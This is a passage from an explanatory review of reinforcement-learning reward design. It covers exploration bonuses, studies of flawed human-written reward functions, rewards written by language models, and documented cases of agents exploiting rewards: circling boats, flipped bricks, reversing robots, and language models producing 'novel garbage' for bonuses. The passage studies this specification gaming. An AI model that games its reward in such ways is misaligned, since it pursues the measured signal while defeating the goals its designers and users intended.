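If the exploration bonus is the squared error of the agent's predictions, a random outcome can keep producing bonuses indefinitely. For a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however often the agent tosses the coin. At a discount factor of 0.99, tossing the coin at every step forever returns 25 in bonuses, which is more than the agent would get by reaching a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

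This is known as the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned much more slowly, but with enough training they sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) overstates this result when it describes an agent that switches channels forever instead of moving.

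The problem also arises without a television. In the experiments on random network distillation, the Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. One agent playing Montezuma's Revenge earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across.

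Random network distillation avoids this trap because the same observation always has the same right answer for the predictor to learn. But that doesn't help if the observations themselves keep changing. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent could look at an image of white noise at any time, and the noise earned the highest bonus. This is probably because every noise image differs from all the earlier ones, so the prediction error stays high.

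Another approach is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and discount that part from the bonus. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states when a noisy television was present, while an agent with the corrected bonus was almost unaffected.

Even a bonus that fades can shape behaviour for a long time if it fades slowly. Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and went in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

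The researchers also had to decide what happens to the bonus when the game ends. If "game over" cuts off all future bonuses, the agent may become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. They therefore let the bonus carry over into the next game, and the agent explored more rooms. They didn't carry over the game's own points, because the agent could then have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose, and repeated this forever.

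### Evidence from Atari games

Burda and colleagues compared three agents on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. All three used the same learning algorithm. The table gives their average final scores:

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next observation | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
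| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

The exploration bonus from random network distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. The agent also had trouble with plans that required it to pass up immediate points. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier for points. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so the agent only rarely stumbled on the solution.

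Ali Taïga and colleagues asked how much of the reported progress came from the bonuses and how much from better learning algorithms or longer training. They added several bonuses to the same algorithm, adjusted the settings on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained each agent five times for 200 million frames. They compared these agents with one that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where a pseudo-count agent reached about 5,000 points. In the other five hard games, the bonuses did no better overall than random actions, and in Gravitar random actions did clearly better. In easier games, the pseudo-count agents usually did worse than the agent without a bonus, while agents with prediction-error bonuses did about as well as it did.

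This shows that success in Montezuma's Revenge is a poor guide to other games. It doesn't refute the results in the table, because Burda and colleagues trained for nearly two billion frames, about ten times as long, and used techniques that Ali Taïga and colleagues left out.

A bonus can also fail when almost everything looks new. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a prediction-error bonus lowered the score in the game Q*bert. The prediction model couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus, and the bonus no longer guided the agent's exploration.

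### Limiting the bonus when it conflicts with the task

Once a bonus fades, only the listed rewards remain, but by then the agent may have settled into a poor policy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map to show how a bonus can misdirect an agent. The agent earned 1 point for each step it spent at one spot at the top. A corridor at the bottom contained dots whose positions changed in every episode, so they stayed novel. Over five runs, an agent with a random network distillation bonus did worse than one without a bonus, because the novelty in the corridor was easier to find than the reward at the top.

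Their solution trains two policies side by side. One maximises only the task reward, and the other maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

The program raises α when the second policy earns less task reward than the first, which makes the bonus matter less, and lowers α when the second policy earns more. When neither policy has found any task reward, they tie, so the bonus can guide the agent freely.

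Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. An agent with a bonus of fixed weight had a 49% chance of outscoring one without a bonus. With the adjustable weight, the chance rose to 65%. An agent with the adjustable weight also had a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games the bonus became less important over time, but in Carnival it became more important late in training, and the score jumped.

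The method doesn't make up for a poor exploration bonus. Its gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with another prediction-error bonus.

### Adjusting the list instead

If a list produces too few rewards for an agent to learn from, a designer can also change the conditions of its entries. Touzet and Santos (1998), in *Automatic Tuning of the Reinforcement Function*, did this for a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles. Its 16 infrared sensors gave 0 near an obstacle and 255 when nothing was in front of them. The list had two entries and a default of zero:

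- sum of all sensor values rises by more than θ₊: +1
- sum of the eight front sensor values is below θ₋: −1

They argue that a robot needs positive, negative and zero rewards. Without positive rewards it can't identify effective actions, and without negative ones it may stay in a dead end for ever. Without zeros, the estimated values jump abruptly between good and bad cases.

Their program therefore let the robot move at random and counted the rewards and penalties over the last 20 moves. It raised θ₊ if more than a fifth of the moves earned a reward and lowered it if fewer did. It adjusted θ₋ in the same way to make penalties equally common. After 500 moves, θ₊ had gone from 0 to 390 and θ₋ from 1,000 to 1,150. The robot then learned for 200 steps with these values.

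Touzet and Santos also tried six other settings, halving or doubling one or both thresholds. Only the tuned thresholds kept the robot further from obstacles than random movement did. *Dynamic update of the reinforcement function during learning* (1999) extended the tuning to all of training and tested it on a smaller robot, which learned to avoid obstacles and follow walls.

This method changes what the entries in the list mean, without adding a new one as a bonus would. The front sensors' readings add up to at most 2,040, so with θ₋ at 1,150 the robot counts as having a "collision" whenever their average is below about 144 out of 255, which may be well before it touches anything. The thresholds reflect how often random moves meet each condition, so a designer who cares about a particular distance would still have to check them.

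### Bonuses for language models that reason

Since 2025, researchers have been adding exploration bonuses to the training of language models. Typically, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem and a program checks the final answers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the intermediate steps receive no reward. If every solution is wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from, like Oudeyer's robot before the ball moves.

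Counting states is hardly possible here. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points to the enormous number of possible texts, and *Count Counts* (2025) to their varying length and the many possible next words. Researchers therefore have to decide what makes an answer new. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods based on final answers, the meaning of the text and the model's internal activity.

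Some of the new formulas are close relatives of the old ones. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested one that summarises the model's internal activity for each answer as a vector φ of length 1. The bonus is

√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), with Σ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over past correct answers.

If all n correct answers the model has produced have exactly this φ, the formula gives 1/√(1 + n), which is almost the bonus Strehl and Littman analysed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a similar score to compare answers to the same prompt, and adds it to the main reward with a weight of 0.1.

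Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when wrong answers could also earn the bonus, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 plus the bonus, and a wrong one earns −1. Excessive length lowers either score by at most 1 point, so every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, however large the bonus is.

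*ExTra* (2026) has the same restriction and identifies another problem. Many training methods rescale the rewards within each group of answers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers are correct and two are wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which rescale to 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one correct answer gets a novelty bonus of 1 before the rescaling, the results are about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The bonus has reduced the other correct answer's rescaled reward from 1 to about 0.30. *ExTra* avoids this by adding the bonus after the rescaling.

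A bonus can also be designed not to fade. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for correct answers containing words to which an earlier, frozen copy of the model assigns low probability. Because the copy isn't updated, an answer's probability under it stays the same however often the new model writes that answer. However, the bonus compares correct answers to the same problem, so it can't favour any of them once they are all equally improbable under the copy.

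Punjwani and Goldblum provide the most detailed measurements of what a bonus achieves. They trained three small models on maths problems without a bonus, with a bonus from random network distillation, and with a procedure that keeps exploration separate. In this procedure, copies of the model, called explorers, train with the bonus. A filter discards their answers that are wrong, too long or contain repetition loops, then picks the shortest remaining answer to each problem. Another copy, the student, learns from these answers and then trains without a bonus. The next round starts from the trained student.

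The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five maths benchmarks, with one attempt per problem:

| Model | Before training | No bonus | Bonus added directly | Separate explorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 34.8 |

Directly adding the bonus lowered accuracy by about half a point, even though only correct answers received it. It also made the answers more varied. On one maths competition, the smallest model's average number of different final answers per problem rose from 8.5 to 9.4. But each problem has only one right answer, so the extra ones were wrong.

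Training with the direct bonus also made the models modestly worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The reward covered only mathematics, so it did not discourage these drops, just as the box-moving robot's reward did not discourage breaking the vase.

The separate explorers raised accuracy by roughly four to six points over training without a bonus, with the same number of training updates, and avoided the general decline. The bonus accounts for only part of this gain, because the filtering and the student's own training also contribute. When Punjwani and Goldblum left out either the filter or the student's final training, the smallest model did slightly worse on one benchmark than with ordinary training.

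Results from other groups are mixed. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) reward whole sets of answers for being both accurate and varied in their reasoning, and report that the model becomes more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a model that looks up information a 0.1 bonus for retrieving a set of pages that no other run in the same batch had retrieved. The range of problems it could solve grew less than with the task reward alone. However, a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence against the bonus. The model also used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before training, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

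## How often does a reward list express what its author meant?

Several researchers have measured how often people write reward lists whose best policy isn't the one they wanted. In small test worlds, between a third and just over half of the lists failed, whether experts or beginners wrote them. The rate depends heavily on how hard the task is and on what counts as a failure. Published reward functions for self-driving cars did worse than the lists in these test worlds.

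### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Eighteen were PhD students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates.

The grid has food in one corner, water in another, and some walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

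The whole reward consists of four numbers. The table shows the task metric written as a reward, next to a list by one of the experts:

| State | Task metric | One expert's list |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Participants had an hour to choose the four numbers in the reward list, a learning algorithm and its settings, and they could train agents and revise their choices. On average they tried about four different lists. Copying the task metric would have worked, because all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

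Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted list and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the policy derived from the metric itself. Of the 30 lists, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had to write a list that worked in every layout, so 16 of them (53%) failed.

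Whoever wrote the list in the table reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst is better than avoiding hunger. The numbers follow this order exactly, but the best policy under this list is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

A rough calculation without discounting shows why. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food and water can be nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks back thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4. Even if the agent earned −1 from being thirsty on one step in eleven, it would still earn about 5.1 by staying. The trip would usually earn less than 3.7, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without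 becoming thirsty.

Avoiding thirst matters in this task only because it allows the agent to eat. The list gives the agent 0.3 for each step it isn't thirsty, so it can collect that reward without eating, much as the corridor robot could collect its reward for backing away without patrolling.

Most of the experts (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state was. Ho and colleagues found something similar in people training virtual dogs, but these experts had studied agents that add up their rewards, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One of them warned that a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. That expert's own list, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] in the order of the table, still failed when the food and water were far apart. Most trips aren't perfect, and by the same rough calculation even a perfect trip earns 14.05, compared with 14 for staying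 at the water.

### Lists that suit one learner

Even a list whose best policy is the intended one may work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 lists for Hungry Thirsty, after discarding some that obviously rewarded drinking forever. They trained Q-learning agents ten times with each list and counted the steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed the discount factor or the step size and compared how the lists ranked.

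Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Settings compared | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Step sizes 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that the two settings agree about 53.5% of the time on which of two randomly chosen lists is better, which is barely above chance. The list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave about 94,300 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

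Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers used four algorithms to train agents on 107 lists that the experts had tried and that were valid in the easy layouts. Agreement between the algorithms' rankings of the lists ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and was 0.25 for the remaining pair. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 lists was the task metric itself.

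A designer who revises a reward list by trial and error partly fits it to the algorithm used for testing. Of 22 experts who tried several lists and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another list that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a list that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger with one algorithm, then submitted a list that gave about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The submitted list may have worked well with the expert's own settings, which the researchers replaced for this test. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

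The low agreement doesn't measure how many lists are wrong, because the scores come from the training period and so reflect how fast an agent learns as well as what the list rewards. The scores also come from a single small world.

### Beginners programming a household robot

Experts may do badly partly because they have to choose numbers. Ayalew and colleagues built a household-robot interface that uses priority levels instead. They tested it with 409 people recruited online, 7.6% of whom had any experience with reinforcement learning. Each participant used one of four interfaces to program a simulated robot for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee or clearing toys out of the kitchen.

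| Interface | What the user writes | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Steps in order, with loops and conditions | 72% |
| Trigger-action | Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" | 68% |
| Goals only | Goals and their priorities | 60% |
| Full | Goals, relevant states and possible actions | 51% |

For tasks with a random starting situation, a program counted as correct only if it worked in all five simulated runs. The goals-only interface did significantly worse than the sequential one, but its difference from the trigger-action interface could be due to chance. Goals-only programs were also the shortest, averaging about three blocks compared with ten for trigger-action rules.

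Of the participants who failed with the full interface, 49% had left out states or actions that the planner needed. A robot can't use an action that isn't on its list, so it may be unable to reach a goal even if the goal is correct. The goals-only interface includes every state and action automatically, which probably explains much of its advantage over the full one.

Another common mistake was to enter each step of the task as a goal instead of the final result. Of those who failed with the full interface, 38% made this mistake, as did 34% of those who failed with goals only. The robot earns reward in every state that meets a goal. If "holding the coffee" and "the coffee is with the person" have equal priority, it can earn as much by holding the coffee for ever as by delivering it.

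Unclear priorities affected 23% of users who failed with the full interface and 30% of those who failed with goals only. In one task, the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in, so users had to rank avoiding the person above being in the kitchen.

A further 23% and 20% respectively chose goals that made sense to them but not from the robot's position. The robot detects only what is in the same room and remembers nothing, so it can confirm that the kitchen has no toys only while it is there, even though the toys' new place is somewhere else.

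People also made errors with the conventional interfaces. Among those who failed with trigger-action rules, 33% had written conflicting rules and 30% had left out essential ones. In tasks that required a loop, 37% of those who failed with the sequential interface hadn't used one. People who aren't programmers often have trouble telling a robot what to do, whether they write rewards or use another method.

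### Novices with a table of scores

Rani and colleagues asked novices to watch a video of a robot and fill in a table of scores that would make the robot behave as it did in the video. The table had a numerical score for each pair of a fact and an action. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car, and each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. Participants also described the same behaviour with a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end.

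For each table of scores, a program computed the best policy and checked whether it matched the video. The researchers ran a main study and two variants:

| Study | People | Answers per method | Correct rewards | Correct goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 46.7% | 17.8% |
| Videos highlighting facts that stop being true | 5 | 15 | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Scores for facts without actions, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

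The figure for goals in the main study was low because people often included facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. No plan can satisfy such a goal. Ayalew and colleagues found the same habit of describing steps. A table of scores can still work, because the robot can collect points for holding the suitcase and put it down later. Once the videos made clear which facts had stopped being true, the difference between the methods nearly disappeared.

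People mostly wrote too much, although Rani and colleagues had expected them to write too little. Of the 21 correct tables in the main study, 16 were overspecified, meaning they had more non-zero scores than the behaviour required. Four were underspecified and one was minimal. In both variants, every correct table was overspecified. Overspecification did no harm in the study because the robot's circumstances never changed.

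Novices found scores harder than goals, even where they got scores right more often. On average, they took 149 seconds to fill in a table of scores and 82 seconds to write a goal, and most said goals were easier.

### Why the studies disagree

Rani and colleagues conclude that novices are better at writing rewards than researchers generally assume. But the 46.7% success rate in their main study is the same as the rate Booth and colleagues found for experts. The comparison with goals and the higher success rates in the two variants are more favourable to their conclusion.

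The novices also had an easier task, because their table had to produce one behaviour in one setting, while the experts' list had to work in 12 layouts. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the experts' lists were valid, well above any of the novices' rates. The novices' worlds involved no chance, and the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop, which ruled out the error in the list that made drinking for ever the best policy. However, the experts could train agents and revise their lists before submitting them.

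The samples are too small for precise comparisons. If 10 of 15 people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 88%. The range for the experts' failure rate is about 34% to 72%. The 45 answers in the novices' main study also came from only 15 people, so they carry less information than 45 independent answers would.

An earlier experiment shows that success depends heavily on the task. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, gave 32 computer science students 45 minutes to write additional rewards that would speed up a Q-learning agent. Half of them worked on a grid game in which two predators had to catch their prey. Fifteen of these 16 students wrote rewards that improved the agent, nearly all by rewarding the predators for moving towards the prey.

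The other 16 worked on the video game *Super Mario Bros*, and 11 of them submitted flawed rewards. Rewarding Mario for moving right, towards the princess, doesn't work well because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit, since each test of a Mario agent took up to half a minute. "Flawed" means that the additional rewards didn't help the agent learn, so the best policy under some of these lists may still have been the right one. The failure rate was still 69% for Mario and 6% for the other task, though the students were similar and had the same amount of time.

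### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Professional researchers with months to work on a reward might do better than volunteers with an hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. It shares several authors with the study of experts, so the two studies are not fully independent.

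For nine of the ten reward functions, the total reward could be estimated both for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total, although practically everyone would rather leave a car parked than let it drive into a certain collision.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step, the reward is the sum of

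- 1 for each metre of progress towards the destination;
- 0.05 for each km/h of increase in speed;
- −0.00002 times the increase in collision damage;
- −2 times the increase in the share of the car that is on the pavement;
- −2 times the increase in the share that is in the opposite lane.

Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car crashes halfway at 60 km/h, having swerved into the opposite lane. It earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is about 501, while a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues count total damage as 1, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. The choice of scale hardly matters, because the damage would have to count as about 25 million before the crash earned less than staying parked.

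Arriving safely earns 1,003, so a perfect driver would still avoid the crash. The low penalty matters for a driver that sometimes makes mistakes, because it determines how much risk is worth taking.

For the two reward functions that ranked parking above crashing, Knox and colleagues calculated this risk. One was for turning at a junction. It gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn therefore earns about 0.8, a collision −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. If p is the probability of success, driving is better than waiting when

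0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) > −1,

which means that p is above 0.835. A car that crashed in 16% of its attempts would thus earn more than one that stayed where it was. Since the turn is only about 20 m long, this amounts to one crash for every 110 m.

The other reward function, the strictest of the nine, still made driving worthwhile at one crash per kilometre. The researchers roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

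These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven reward functions was for a racing game, where safety matters less. The designers may also have kept the penalties low because an agent that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the reward defining the task should still reflect real standards of safety. The designer could start training with a smaller penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

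In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward covered both results and particular ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or overtaking. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward used trial and error.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can automate this trial and error. In an influential early system, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. The procedure works as follows:

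1. GPT-4 receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent with each one that runs and scores the agent on the task metric.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, and GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward functions. The resulting rewards matched or beat the task designers' own on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). The advantage was greatest in complicated tasks with robot hands.

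This percentage describes the best reward functions found in a long search, and a single reward function from GPT-4 was much less reliable. Ma and colleagues report that first attempts didn't always run, and the ones that ran could be far from the best. With 16 attempts, at least one always ran.

An example in their paper shows what such errors can look like. The task is to turn an object to a target orientation with a robot hand. An early version of the reward adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earns more by keeping away from the object. A revision fixes this and adds a penalty for turning the object too fast. Above a speed of 0.5, the penalty is

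0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

The penalty is about 0.12 when the object turns at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so an agent can avoid most of it by turning the object faster. A search that selects rewards by the task metric can keep an entry like this as long as the agent still succeeds.

The 2026 button-pressing run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had similarly uneven results. Eight attempts at one task are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that code can pass an automatic check and still be useless as a reward, so someone has to train an agent with it to find out.

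Automated searches can also fit a reward to one learner, as the human experts did. Ma and colleagues trained every agent for a given task with the same algorithm and settings, and they note that a reward's effectiveness depends on both. The rankings for Hungry Thirsty agreed little, so the reward that wins a search may do much worse with another algorithm.

The search also needs someone to write a task metric. Tandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, argue that for real computer systems, writing this metric is as hard as writing the reward. Users of their program instead set limits that the system should respect and rank the measurements they care about. The program discards reward functions whose agents break the limits too often, then compares the rest on the ranked measurements to choose one.

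In tests on balancing a pole and tuning a database, this produced rewards about as good as Eureka's, and the resulting agents stayed within the users' limits more often. Two small tests are limited evidence. Users also still have to think of every measurement that matters, because any they leave out has no effect on which reward function is chosen.

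## Which unintended behaviours have been documented, and what caused them?

Booth and colleagues could identify faulty lists by computing the best policy, but other researchers discovered their mistakes by training an agent and watching it do something strange. Most of the best-known of these cases date from 1998 to 2019 and involved far weaker learners than those of 2026. But the lists were short enough that the entry that caused the behaviour is usually easy to find, and recent robotics software still produces similar cases.

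### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it gained reward on half of each lap and lost none on the other half. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, which made it easy to avoid falling over.

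Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small numerical example of the problem. The bicycle moves along a row of four places, and the goal lies beyond the last one. The final move into the goal earns 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. To guide the agent, the designer adds 3 to every forward move except the final one. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. After 100 of these round trips, the agent has earned as much as it would for the final move into the goal, and it can keep making them.

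If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything, so the agent gains nothing by turning back.

The soccer robot story is less well documented. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, Krakovna's catalogue, a robot that earned extra reward for touching the ball learned to go up to it and vibrate, touching it as fast as possible. The entry gives no figures and cites *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a theoretical paper that explains some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping. If the story is accurate, the reward had the same fault as the bicycle's, because the robot could earn it repeatedly by touching the ball without getting closer to scoring.

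Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, limited such rewards when they evolved a team of simulated soccer players for the RoboCup-98 competition. They used six scores, ranked by importance. Kicking the ball, however often, could improve a player's result by at most 0.01 per game, while each goal improved it by 1 and winning instead of drawing improved it by 20. A player could therefore never make up for a missed goal by kicking the ball more often. The team placed in the middle of the competing teams, with one win, one draw and one loss.

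*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the most famous example of a repeatable reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

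Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning one that guides the agent towards the real goal. According to OpenAI, though, the researchers took the points from an existing scoring system rather than adding them to guide the agent. That system was made for people, who already understand that they are supposed to finish the race.

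Adding a reward for finishing would have helped only if it was large enough. Suppose the boat collects 3 points at the start of every 60-step lap, the finish line is 200 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling forever then gives a discounted return of 3/(1 − 0.99⁶⁰), or about 6.6. A reward of 20 for finishing, discounted over 200 steps, adds only about 2.7. Leaving aside any points from targets on the way, the reward for finishing would have to be about 50 for leaving the lagoon to match the return from circling.

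Other game-playing programs learned similar loops. The catalogue includes a 2019 agent that stayed on the first floor in the Atari game Elevator Action and killed the first enemy over and over. It also describes a 2018 program that played Q*bert by luring an opponent off a cliff. Each time, the program earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this for ever.

### Conditions that stand in for the goal

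A reward can also fail when its condition is easier to meet than the goal it represents. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their reward had three basic entries:

- fingers close to the first brick: 0.125
- first brick at least 3 cm above the table: 0.25
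- bricks stacked: 1

The second entry was meant to reward grasping. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But in one version of the reward, the program measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The agent could therefore raise it without picking the brick up, which was harder.

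Krakovna and colleagues explain that, to rule out such solutions, the reward would also have to require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. People take both conditions for granted when they think of stacking, so a designer can easily forget to write them down.

Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same project. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, the agent kept holding the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

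Whether holding the brick was the best policy depends on how often that version gave the stacking reward. If it gave the reward only once, holding the brick for five steps would earn 1.25, which is more than the stacking reward. If it gave the reward at every step after stacking, the agent should have let go, but it could have learned this only by getting through the unrewarded steps by chance.

The researchers made these mistakes while developing the reward, and they eventually got the arm to stack bricks. They had good reason to add the intermediate entries, because the arm failed to learn the task when it was rewarded only for stacking. A reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding one for reaching sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It succeeded only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached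 the second.

An earlier case in the catalogue has almost the same fault as the flipped brick. In 2008, a researcher evolved virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by the height of the block that had originally been closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which lifted the block without a jump.

Replacing the written condition with a learned one doesn't necessarily help. In a 2019 case from the catalogue, a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task supplied the reward for a robot pushing an object onto a marker. The robot moved its arm in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier gave a 100% probability of success although the robot hadn't solved the task.

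### Two negative terms with a positive product

A more recent case comes from *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot-simulation software Isaac Sim that was online in October 2025. Small wheeled robots called Jetbots have to drive in a commanded direction. The reward is the robot's forward speed multiplied by a score for how well the direction it is facing matches the command. The speed is negative when the robot reverses, and the score ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction.

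A robot that faces the right way and drives forward at a speed of 1 earns 1 × 1 = 1. If the command points behind the robot and the robot reverses at the same speed, it earns (−1) × (−1), which is also 1. The simulated Jetbots learned to reverse instead of turning round.

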